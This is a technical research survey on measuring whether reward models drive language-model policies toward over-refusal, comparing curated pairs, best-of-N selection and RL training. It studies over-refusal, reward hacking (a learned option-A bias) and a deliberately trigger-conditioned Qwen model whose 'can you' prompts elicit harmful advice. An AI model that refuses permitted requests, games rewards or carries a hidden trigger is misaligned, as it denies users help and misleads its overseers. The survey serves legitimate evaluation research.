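OpenAI has since moved away from rewarding a simple choice between refusing and complying, and presents the safe-completion training used for GPT-5 as a successor to Rule-Based Rewards. Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

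The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning. It measured safety and helpfulness instead of refusal share, which is sensible when partial compliance is often the best response. For a reward of this kind, a tester should plot a third curve for partial compliance, because safe general advice and full instructions both count as non-refusals on the refusal curve.

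*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses, and presents a method that keeps the decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. A reward model that favours such responses could make a policy considerably more useful without changing the refusal share.

### Controls

Because the training set-up can also cause refusals, one run with one reward model is weak evidence that the reward model favours them. The most useful control is a second run with a different reward model and everything else unchanged. If over-refusal rises by ten points in both runs, the cause may be the prompts or the algorithm, although the two reward models could also share a flaw. If it rises in only one, that run's reward model is the more likely cause. Mu and colleagues used this design to compare training with and without the rule-based score.

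A run with a constant reward is the baseline for calculating the reward model's effect on the refusal share. Under GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, so any change in the refusal share must come from other parts of the run. These might include extra example conversations or a bonus for varied output, like the one Kim and Kumar used.

A random reward is a stricter check, because it still causes updates. The tester can shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt, which preserves the size and spread of the scores but removes their connection with refusal. The refusal share should then barely move on average. If it moves consistently in one direction, the training method itself is favouring refusals or answers. Clipping could do this, for instance, because it affects common and rare words differently.

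Neither control would catch every problem. If a run cuts off responses at a maximum length, long answers may lose their endings and receive low scores, while short refusals remain intact. Those scores would be correct for unfinished answers, but the policy could still learn to refuse. Testers should check how many answers reach the limit.

Each run also needs repeating with different random seeds, which determine the responses the policy samples and the order in which it sees the prompts. Suppose three runs with one reward model raise over-refusal by 2, 4 and 9 percentage points, and three with another raise it by 8, 12 and 16. The averages differ by seven points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16, so three seeds per reward model are too few to confirm even this apparently large difference.

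Mu and colleagues averaged their results over five checkpoints near the end of each PPO run because scores varied so much. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't show how much separate runs would differ. Kim and Kumar trained four independent runs and averaged the weights into one final model. That is a good way to get a more reliable model, but it doesn't show how much the runs varied, so a tester should measure each run separately.

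Finally, the prompts should stay the same across reward models. The comparison is still worth repeating with other proportions of harmful prompts, to see whether the reward models rank in the same order. Kim and colleagues trained on five mixes of 2,000 prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful, so they could compare the trade-off between safety and refusal across training methods without relying on a single arbitrary mix. The same design would work for comparing reward models.

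### Cost

Each of the 17 PPO runs that Malik and colleagues carried out took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Scoring an eight-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. If the benchmark runs on a single GPU, as their total for 160 models suggests, one PPO run uses nearly 6,000 times as much computing time. Training a reward model of this size for one pass through its data takes 64 GPU-hours, so one PPO run uses as much computing time as training 12 of them.

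Those runs trained an eight-billion-parameter policy to improve general capability. A test for refusals can be smaller. Kim and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model in five to ten hours on four GPUs (20 to 40 GPU-hours), although on less powerful hardware. A tester may also be able to stop early if the curves for benign and harmful prompts have clearly separated from those of the control runs.

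### Does the result depend on arbitrary choices?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper and colleagues object to judging a reward model by the policy it produces, because the result also depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computing power and many other settings, often chosen for convenience. Nobody knew which of these choices mattered most. If a different learning rate could reverse the result, it seems wrong to attribute it to the reward model.

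A developer about to train a particular policy wants to know what the reward model will do under the planned settings, so a test that ignored those settings would be less useful. The results should vary somewhat with the settings anyway, because any push towards refusals depends on the policy and the strength of the optimisation.

The objection has more force against a published general ranking of reward models. The best response is to vary the settings and check whether the ranking holds. Malik and colleagues did this in a limited way. Some reward models with high benchmark scores had produced disappointing policies, so the team trained with them again using a KL penalty weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the policies still lagged behind. That experiment changed only one setting and measured general capability. A comparable check for refusals would need to vary at least the prompt mix,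 because it mattered so much in OpenAI's experiments.

Casper and colleagues also warn that the same human judgments are often used to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy, so the reward model and the evaluation can share mistakes. Measuring refusals is less prone to this problem because a judge can identify a refusal without deciding whether it was a good response. The risk remains if the judge also supplies the reward. Mu and colleagues' automated evaluation reused judgments from their rule-based reward, which is one reason they added human labels.

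Answering the first objection thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Testing two reward models and a constant reward, each with three seeds and two prompt mixes, requires 18 runs. At 768 GPU-hours each, these would take nearly 14,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than Malik and colleagues used for all their PPO runs. With a policy as small as Kim and colleagues', the 18 runs would take between 360 and 720 GPU-hours. But the Beam results suggest that a small policy may over-refuse far more than a large one trained in the same way, so a developer who uses a small policy to save compute should repeat at least one comparison on the policy they actually plan to train.

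## Why the tests can disagree about the same reward model

Suppose a policy refuses a benign prompt 5% of the time, gives a good answer 9.5% of the time, and gives a bad answer the other 85.5% of the time. The reward model scores good answers 1, refusals 0.5 and bad answers −1.

A tester who compares a refusal with a good answer in a curated pair finds no bias, because the good answer scores higher. Best-of-8 selection more than triples the policy's refusals, which looks like a clear push towards over-refusal, but best-of-64 selection almost eliminates them. The table shows these results and those of training to the optimum with a KL penalty.

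| Optimisation | Refusals | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 16.4% | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| Best-of-16 | 12.1% | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Training, β = 1 | 12.6% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| Training, β = 2/3 | 14.7% | 58.9% | 26.4% |
| Training, β = 1/6 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

In best-of-N selection, a refusal wins when the N samples include at least one refusal and no good answer. The probability that eight samples contain no good answer is 0.905^8, or 45.0%. In 28.6% of cases (0.855^8), all eight are bad answers, so a bad answer wins. That leaves 16.4% of cases in which a refusal wins. The probability of no good answer falls to 20.2% with 16 samples and to under 0.2% with 64.

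For training at β = 1, the multipliers exp(reward/β) are 1.65 for refusals, 2.72 for good answers and 0.37 for bad ones. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 0.082, 0.258 and 0.315, so refusals make up 12.6% of the total. At β = 1/6, the multiplier is 403 for good answers but only 20 for refusals, so good answers make up almost all of the total.

As in the earlier Python example, refusals become more common only while they score above the policy's current average. That average starts at −0.74, because most answers are bad. As β falls, the average rises, reaching the refusals' score of 0.5 at about β = 0.61, where refusals peak at 14.8%. Below about β = 0.22, they are rarer than at the start. With best-of-N selection, the share of refusals similarly peaks at N = 8 and is below 5% from N = 28 onwards.

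This reward model isn't clearly wrong, since many people would rank a polite refusal above a bad answer, and best-of-8 selection cuts bad answers by two thirds. Still, a developer who plans a light training run should expect more refusals, and the curated pair didn't show this. The tester could have seen it by comparing the refusal with a randomly chosen answer from this policy, because the refusal would have scored higher nine times out of ten.

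### Rankings and score gaps

Selection and training can also disagree because only training depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the next table, the refusal's score changes but always stays between the bad answer's score and the good answer's.

| Refusal's score | Best-of-8 | Best-of-64 | Training, β = 1 | Training, β = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 16.4% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 33.1% |
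| 0.5 | 16.4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| −0.9 | 16.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Selection gives the same results in every row. When refusals score 0.99, best-of-64 selection nearly eliminates them, but strong training raises them to a third of responses. Because of the penalty, the difference between 0.99 and 1 has little effect on training, so refusals and good answers both become more common and stay close to their original ratio of about one to two. When refusals score −0.9, training reduces them at every value of β because the starting policy's average score is already higher than that, whereas best-of-8 selection triples them.

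Razin and colleagues found the same difference between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning in their work on general quality. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, because it picks the best response from any set of samples. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee. In their training experiment, the policy improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a less accurate one. The perfectly accurate model gave the starting policy's responses a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the less accurate model.

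After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures don't imply that accuracy is harmful, because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The researchers also say that the relationship depends on which reward models are included.

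Widely spread scores can also be inaccurate. Among the public reward models in the study, RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most. But because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise to match. A policy trained against a reward model that wrongly favours refusals by a wide margin would presumably learn that error quickly too.

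Score gaps can even determine whether refusals rise or fall. Dividing every score in the original example by ten changes neither pairwise accuracy nor the result of best-of-N selection at any N, because the responses keep the same ranking. But training at β = 1/6 now has the effect that β = 5/3 had before, so the refusal share rises from 5% to 9.5% instead of falling to 2.6%. GRPO would treat both sets of scores alike, because it rescales them within each group.

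### What happened when Malik and colleagues trained policies

Malik and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of all three tests on real reward models, and it concerns capability. They found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. They then chose 17 with a wide range of benchmark scores and trained a policy against each with PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had also supplied the responses for best-of-16 selection.

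The table shows six of the 17, with their numbers from the paper. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
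| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Model 13 scored highest of the 17 on both the benchmark and best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained on it with PPO scored only 54.5, barely above the starting policy's 54.1. Model 9 came third from last in best-of-16 selection, but its PPO policy scored 60.2, about the same as a Tulu model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data.

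Across all 17 reward models, the rank correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO results is about 0.13. Excluding the three models deliberately trained on flipped labels, it is −0.36. For the remaining 14, the benchmark's correlation with the PPO results is even lower, at −0.72. Sampling from the policy was therefore not enough by itself to predict which reward models would train it well.

The two tests agreed on the worst reward models, 11 and 12, which came last both in best-of-16 selection and after PPO. Best-of-N selection could therefore screen for severe flaws, even though it failed to rank the better reward models.

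Malik and colleagues attribute the disappointing runs to mismatches between the reward model and the policy's training. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that scored between 54.5 and 56.4. Two others shared the policy's base model but had learned only from Skywork's prompts, which differed from the prompts used in PPO, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The nine reward models with neither mismatch nor flipped labels produced policies that all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, the rank correlation between PPO score and best-of-16 performance is zero, which isn't surprising when the PPO scores are so close.

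The mismatch is a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why best-of-16 selection didn't reveal the problem. The reward models had scored samples from the same starting policy, and the Llama-based ones had done so very accurately. PPO may have led the policy to write different kinds of responses, which the Llama-based reward models scored less reliably. The choice of prompts may also have mattered, because selection applied each reward model directly to the test questions, whereas PPO applied it to a separate set of training prompts before the policy was tested. Differences in the scale of the scores could also have contributed, since the main runs all used the same KL penalty weight. The gap remained in a repeat with a somewhat lower weight, but that is a weak check on scale. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

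The original RewardBench failed in the same way. The three Llama-based reward models also had the three highest scores on it, between 88.6 and 89.3, while Model 8, which produced the best policy, scored 76.2.

None of these results measures refusals. The seven tasks used for best-of-16 selection included no safety test. The PPO figures are averages over nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite, and Malik and colleagues don't say whether any of them tests safety. If one does, a nine-point drop on it would lower the average by only one point.

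The team also reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. That is reasonable for comparing capability, but it would be a poor way to look for over-refusal. In the worked example, refusals rise and then fall, so a tester who looked only at the checkpoint with the best answers would miss the rise, which a developer who stopped training earlier would see.

### Earlier comparisons, including one on safety prompts

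Researchers had noticed the weak link between benchmark accuracy and training results before RewardBench 2. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different fractions of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the standard of quality for judging the other nine. They then optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each reward model and measured how much of the achievable gain, according to that standard, the resulting policy achieved.

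The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this gain was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. For RewardBench's safety prompts alone, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53.

Of these results, the one for safety prompts is the closest to a test of refusals, but it is a reward score, not the share of responses that were refusals. It also pools benign and harmful prompts, so opposite changes in the two groups could cancel out.

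Wen and colleagues also checked whether a pairwise test predicts better when its responses come from the policy itself. When they replaced RewardBench's responses with Llama 3 8B's own, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N selection and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. On-policy pairs were therefore not consistently better, at least for general quality.

The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more. Accuracy on pairs of a middling response and a poor one was most informative for best-of-N selection. Accuracy on pairs of a very good response and a middling one was most informative for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty and changed the policy more. The worked example has the same pattern. Under weak optimisation, the refusal share depends mostly on how refusals compare with bad answers, and under strong optimisation on how they compare with good ones. Curated pairs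 could include both comparisons with little extra work.

Frick, Li and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). To check it, they trained language models against several reward models and had people vote on the results on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Among leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to yield worse language models. Their own benchmark offers little evidence about refusals, because they removed potentially harmful conversations from its human preference data.

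In a more recent example, Dou, Liu and colleagues (*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, 2025) built two reward models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, that performed about equally well on tests of human preference. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against the smaller one raised its average score on 20 capability benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7, while training it against the larger one raised the score to 56.3.

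None of these teams measured refusal shares with both kinds of test on the same reward models. The nearest case is the faulty reward model in OpenAI's work on Rule-Based Rewards, which looked almost neutral on benign prompts but produced a policy that refused all of them. One case shows that the tests can disagree about refusals, but not how often they do. A study of perhaps ten reward models would be far more informative if it reported, separately for benign and harmful prompts, each model's accuracy on curated pairs and how much best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning each change the refusal share.

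### Bias in the reward model or in the policy's responses?

Sometimes two tests disagree because a kind of response becomes more common for reasons unrelated to the feature that defines it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created such a case on purpose by fine-tuning a Qwen model to give two kinds of response when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, whatever the subject. The other didn't mention AI and told the user to do something harmful.

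They then tested four public reward models that had played no part in this. For 1,000 prompts, they had a language model write two responses with similar content, only one of which kept mentioning AI. All four reward models usually preferred the response that didn't mention AI, so they passed the bias test. But when the team used them for best-of-N selection from the Qwen policy, responses that mentioned AI became more common as N grew.

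| Reward model | Preferred the AI version in matched pairs | Average score difference in matched pairs | Average score difference during selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The differences are the average score of responses that mention AI minus the average score of those that don't. Mentioning AI lowered the score in the matched pairs. But when the policy's own responses mentioned AI, their advice was usually also helpful and safe, which affected the score much more than the mention did.

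One could argue that this is a bias in the reward models, since a reward model is meant to produce good policies and training with any of these will produce one that keeps bringing up AI. Users will find that just as annoying whatever the cause.

The scores are strong evidence against that view. To stop the increase, the Skywork reward model would have to lower the score of responses that mention AI by about another 31 points, nearly seven times its existing penalty. It would then often score harmful instructions above helpful answers that mention AI too much, which would make it a worse reward model by almost any standard. The fault lies in the policy, which had few or no helpful responses without the keyword.

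In the same paper, Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between the Qwen policy's responses, and this model was itself biased, preferring the AI version in 76.9% of the matched pairs. Judges had chosen the better advice, which usually mentioned AI, and the reward model had learned to favour both better advice and mentions of AI. For this reward model, the matched pairs and the selection test agreed.

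Changing the policy can help show whether an effect comes from the reward model or from the original policy's responses. In two ordinary models, mentioning AI had no special link with quality. Selection with SARM, one of the public reward models, did not increase mentions of AI in either model. PPO against reward models trained on the skewed comparisons increased the share of responses mentioning AI from 10.0% to 21.4% for one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the other. The bias in those reward models therefore carried over to new policies, while the effect seen with SARM depended on the original policy's responses.

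Something similar could easily happen with refusals. Safety training often teaches a policy to write careful, polite refusals, but the same policy may write sloppy answers to borderline questions. Selection would then favour refusals even if the reward model had no particular bias towards them. To check, a tester could keep the reward model and switch to a policy that writes better answers to the same benign prompts. If selection no longer favours refusals, the original policy's poor answers were probably the main cause. In that case, better example answers in fine-tuning may be a safer fix than changing the reward model.

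The comparison is limited, though, because a tester can vary whether advice mentions AI without changing its quality, but can't do the same with refusals. Refusing a benign request is itself a failure to help, so no refusal can match a full answer in quality. Someone therefore has to decide how bad an answer must be before a refusal is preferable.

Hahm and colleagues engineered their policy to have a strong link between quality and an unwanted feature, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. Their results suggest that selection can favour the feature even without a strong link. When responses with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection still raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds of response were about equally good, selection did not increase it. Those two experiments used reward models trained on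 the policy's own comparisons, so they don't show how much a slight advantage would matter with an independent reward model.

### Identical scores on fixed data, different policies afterwards

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem for developers who want to know whether their correction of a bias in a reward model worked. The paper constructs four cases that share the same reward model, correction, test data and KL penalty weight, and differ only in the starting policy. Any score computed from the test data is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

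After optimisation, the four cases turn out differently:

- the correction improves the policy and has no side effects;
- it improves the policy but also changes another unwanted feature;
- it makes the policy no better, or worse, and shifts the problem to another feature;
- it goes too far and makes the policy worse, without affecting other unwanted features.

The proof uses a simplified setting in which scores are linear and responses follow normal distributions. It shows that training can produce different outcomes after identical test results, not that it usually does. But the reason applies widely, because the result of training depends on the starting policy, and fixed test data contains no information about that policy unless the data was sampled from it. Similarly, when a developer reduces over-refusal on a set of curated pairs, the improved accuracy is real, but its effect on refusals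 depends on which answers and refusals the policy writes.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring the policies optimised before and after the correction, provided the tester tracks true quality and every relevant feature. This condition is demanding because nobody can list every feature that might change. For example, a tester who counts only refusals could miss that a policy has replaced them with vague answers.

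Their main experiment shows how correcting one problem can cause another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model that Hahm and colleagues tested, and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of one) in the response. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Runs without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general.

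They also found that an overall correlation can hide length bias within individual prompts. Across a whole set of responses, a published method for removing length bias reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, all four of the leading reward models they tested now favoured shorter responses on one benchmark, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The overall figure combined differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only differences between responses to the same prompt affect which response wins.

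Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a reward model test it with either best-of-N selection or a short PPO or GRPO run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. Given Malik and colleagues' PPO results, a good result from selection alone should probably count for less than one from training, at least when the developer intends to train with the reward model.

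Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals, but a length penalty could easily affect how many there are, because refusals are short. The weaker of their two settings deducted 4 points per 100 tokens. A 300-token answer would lose 12 points and a 30-token refusal would lose 1.2, a difference of 10.8 points in favour of refusing. That is more than the standard deviation of this reward model's scores in Hahm and colleagues' matched pairs, which was 9.4. A developer could add such a penalty to make answers more concise, confirm that they are shorter, and not notice that some of them have become refusals.

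## Responses the policy rarely or never produces

In the worked examples so far, the policy produced every important kind of response at least a few percent of the time. A safety-trained policy may comply with a harmful prompt far less often. Its samples then contain little evidence of how the reward model scores compliance, which is the best argument for curated pairs.

### The coverage argument

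A sampling test scores only the responses the policy writes, and a safety-trained policy seldom writes harmful ones. A reward model could therefore strongly favour harmful compliance and still pass a best-of-N test.

Suppose a policy complies with harmful prompts 0.1% of the time. Only 1.6% of 16-sample sets would contain a compliant response, so best-of-16 selection would raise harmful compliance to 1.6% even if the reward model always ranked compliance first. A tester with 100 prompts and 16 samples for each would have a one-in-five chance of seeing no compliant response. The same reward model would fail all 100 pairs in a curated set, because every pair includes a compliant response.

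Reward models can acquire this fault by accident. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained the reward models in *WildReward* on users' reactions in real conversations. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot correctly refuses, so the raw reactions mark some good refusals as bad. The team used a language model to find and correct about 572 such labels, and the final dataset had 186,000 examples. Without the corrections, a reward model with four billion parameters scored the refusal higher in only 28.5% of RM-Bench's harmful pairs. With them, that figure rose to 90.4%, but accuracy on benign pairs fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The curated pairs made both problems obvious. Selection from a policy that nearly always refuses harmful prompts would probably have shown little of the problem on harmful prompts.

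The weakest premise of the coverage argument is that policies seldom comply with harmful prompts. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. If every model complied fully with every prompt 17% of the time, about 95% of 16-sample sets would include at least one fully compliant response. But compliance is probably concentrated among permissive models and milder prompts, so the coverage argument is strongest for cautious policies and the most clearly harmful requests, where mistakes are also most serious.

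The ranks of rare responses are also worth checking, even when their overall share hardly changes. If a pool contains two compliant responses to different prompts, and the reward model ranks each first out of 16, the chance of that under random ranking is 1 in 256.

### Would training reinforce a response that never appears?

One reply is that a response too rare to appear in the samples is also too rare for a short training run to reinforce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. In the paper's simplified setting, a response affects each update in proportion to its current probability, so one with a probability of 0.1% has very little effect.

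They compare two reward functions that differ only on a set of rare responses. Policies trained on the two stay close until time T, meaning that their probabilities for any group of responses differ by at most ε, if

starting probability of the rare set ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest difference between the two rewards, and B is the largest size of the vectors that represent responses in the model. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is 1 in 1,000 at T = 0.23 but about 1 in 2.2 million at T = 1. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. Beyond the limit, the policies may still stay close, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

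Suppose a policy has only two responses, a refusal that scores 0 and a compliant answer that scores 1. Its logits follow Geodesic's update rule with a constant of proportionality of 1 and no KL penalty. If compliance starts at 10%, it reaches 50% after 6.6 units of training time. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes 506 units. Compliance is still only 0.2% halfway through those 506 units and doesn't reach 1% until nearly nine tenths of them have passed, so a short run and most of a long one would look safe.

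Rarity slows the change but doesn't necessarily limit the final probability. A response that starts at 0.1% and scores 7β above the alternative ends up at 52% at the optimum with a KL penalty. Real training can be faster than this example, as in the 60-step GRPO run by Khursheed, Morris and Roger. The reply is therefore reasonable for a short, light run, but it doesn't justify extending that run without further tests.

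### Changing the prompts or the policy

The reply also assumes that the prompts stay the same. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes small models that learned a preference for option A during training on mathematics questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge test they were not trained on, the Qwen2.5-1.5B models with this preference chose A for roughly 72–80% of questions, compared with 24–32% for models from unbiased runs. The test was deliberately narrow and had nothing to do with refusals, but it shows that training can make a choice common on prompts where the original model avoided it. A policy rewarded for answering borderline requests might similarly start answering clearly harmful ones, even if it never did so in the tester's samples.

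Curated pairs can include responses the policy rarely or never produces, but they are still limited because they come from particular prompts. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), strong models learned to judge responses using a weaker model's labels. One method did well on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset used for training, but transferred poorly to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. A tester should therefore include pairs from more than one source.

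The reply is weakest when someone reuses the reward model with another policy. Under best-of-16 selection, a reward model that always ranks compliance first would raise the cautious policy's rate of harmful compliance from 0.1% to 1.6%. If another policy started at 10%, the same reward model would raise its rate to 81%. Anyone who publishes a reward model should expect such reuse, and cannot sample from every policy that others might train with it.

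Reusing a reward model can cause problems even when it has no such fault, as with the Llama-based reward models that trained a Tulu policy poorly. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe for a good reward model in one's own training process instead of just taking the model itself. This produces a new reward model, so the developer has to repeat the refusal tests.

### Partial compliance

Sampling can miss useful responses, such as partial compliance. The user study by Zheng and colleagues used 20 questions that seem harmless on their own, such as a request for classic jokes. Each question came with either a benign or a malicious motive, and GPT-4o wrote a response of each of the five types. The 480 participants rated 3,840 responses in total on seven-point scales. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for full compliance.

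| Response type | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | +2.31 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | +2.85 |

The team then collected responses from nine language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking ones from the CASE-Bench benchmark. The models partially complied less often than they refused in other ways. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones trained on safe completions may behave differently.

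Li and colleagues' more recent figure of 4% doesn't settle this, because they define partial compliance as delivering a recognisable part of what the user asked for. Under their scheme, general safe information would often count as non-compliance with an alternative. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a judge that separates genuine compliance from "pseudo-compliance", which includes partial refusals and overly cautious responses. A compliance rate from such a judge would not, on its own, show how many responses fell between a full answer and a flat refusal.

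The next table shows how Zheng and colleagues' five reward models and GPT-4o scored three of the response types on the CASE-Bench questions without a stated motive. The scores are averages, in standard deviations from each model's mean.

| Reward model or judge | Bare refusal | Partial compliance | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.62 | −1.54 | −0.35 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.78 | −1.24 | −0.41 |
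| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | −0.24 | −0.94 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | −0.83 | 0.20 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

All six models scored bare refusals above partial compliance, and four gave partial compliance the lowest score of any response type, even below full compliance. For harmless-looking questions without a stated motive, however, four of the six ranked partial compliance second out of five, usually behind full compliance. The models therefore undervalue partial compliance mainly when a request looks harmful or the user states a malicious motive.

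The partial-compliance responses may also have scored lower because the team instructed GPT-4o to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and a reward model can reasonably give vague responses low scores. A well-written safe completion that gives useful general advice and states its limits openly might score better. Someone would have to write and score such responses to find out.

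Best-of-N selection from the nine language models would probably miss this preference. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses partially comply and the reward model always ranks them last. Best-of-16 selection would then cut their share to almost zero but barely change the share of refusals. On 250 prompts, it would remove only two or three partially compliant responses, and even a reward model with no preference would select none about 8% of the time. Their share can fall by only one percentage point, though it could rise much further if the reward model overvalued them.

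The preference for bare refusals still matters if the developer later wants more partial compliance. Suppose new fine-tuning examples produce a policy that partially complies half the time and gives bare refusals otherwise. If every response earned the Llama-based Skywork model's average score for its type, and β were one standard deviation, training to the optimum would cut partial compliance from 50% to 12%. Best-of-N selection from the new policy would reveal the problem, but scoring curated responses could reveal it before the developer built that policy.

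### Combining curated and sampled responses

A tester can build pairs from the policy's own samples by matching a refusal with an answer to the same prompt. Both responses are then realistic and come from the same model. But only prompts that produce both refusals and answers yield pairs, so the test still misses responses the policy doesn't produce. The pairs also become outdated as training changes the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a training method that repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy, and a tester could do the same at each checkpoint.

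Shang and colleagues suggest keeping the fixed pairs and using samples only to estimate the policy's average reward. Their "harm-aware accuracy" doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below that average, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. In the Python example, a refusal scores 1 and a bare command scores 0. Ranking the refusal higher counts as an error for a policy with an average reward of 0.2, but not for one with an average of 1.4. The measure can also detect a preference for harmful compliance in a policy that almost always refuses. Such a policy's average reward is close to the score of a refusal, so a compliant response that outscores the refusal is usually above the average too.

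The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is modest. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models on general preference data, not refusals. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Pooling responses from several policies covers more kinds of response. The 3,200 responses that Li and colleagues collected include roughly 540 cases of full compliance and 130 of partial compliance. Getting that many from a very cautious policy would take a huge number of samples. But the share of refusals in a mixed pool doesn't describe any one policy, so a change in that share under selection doesn't predict what will happen to the policy a developer plans to train. Differences between the models that wrote the responses can also confound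 the comparison, as with RewardBench 2's safety items, so the tester should record which model wrote each response and, where possible, compare refusals with answers from the same model.

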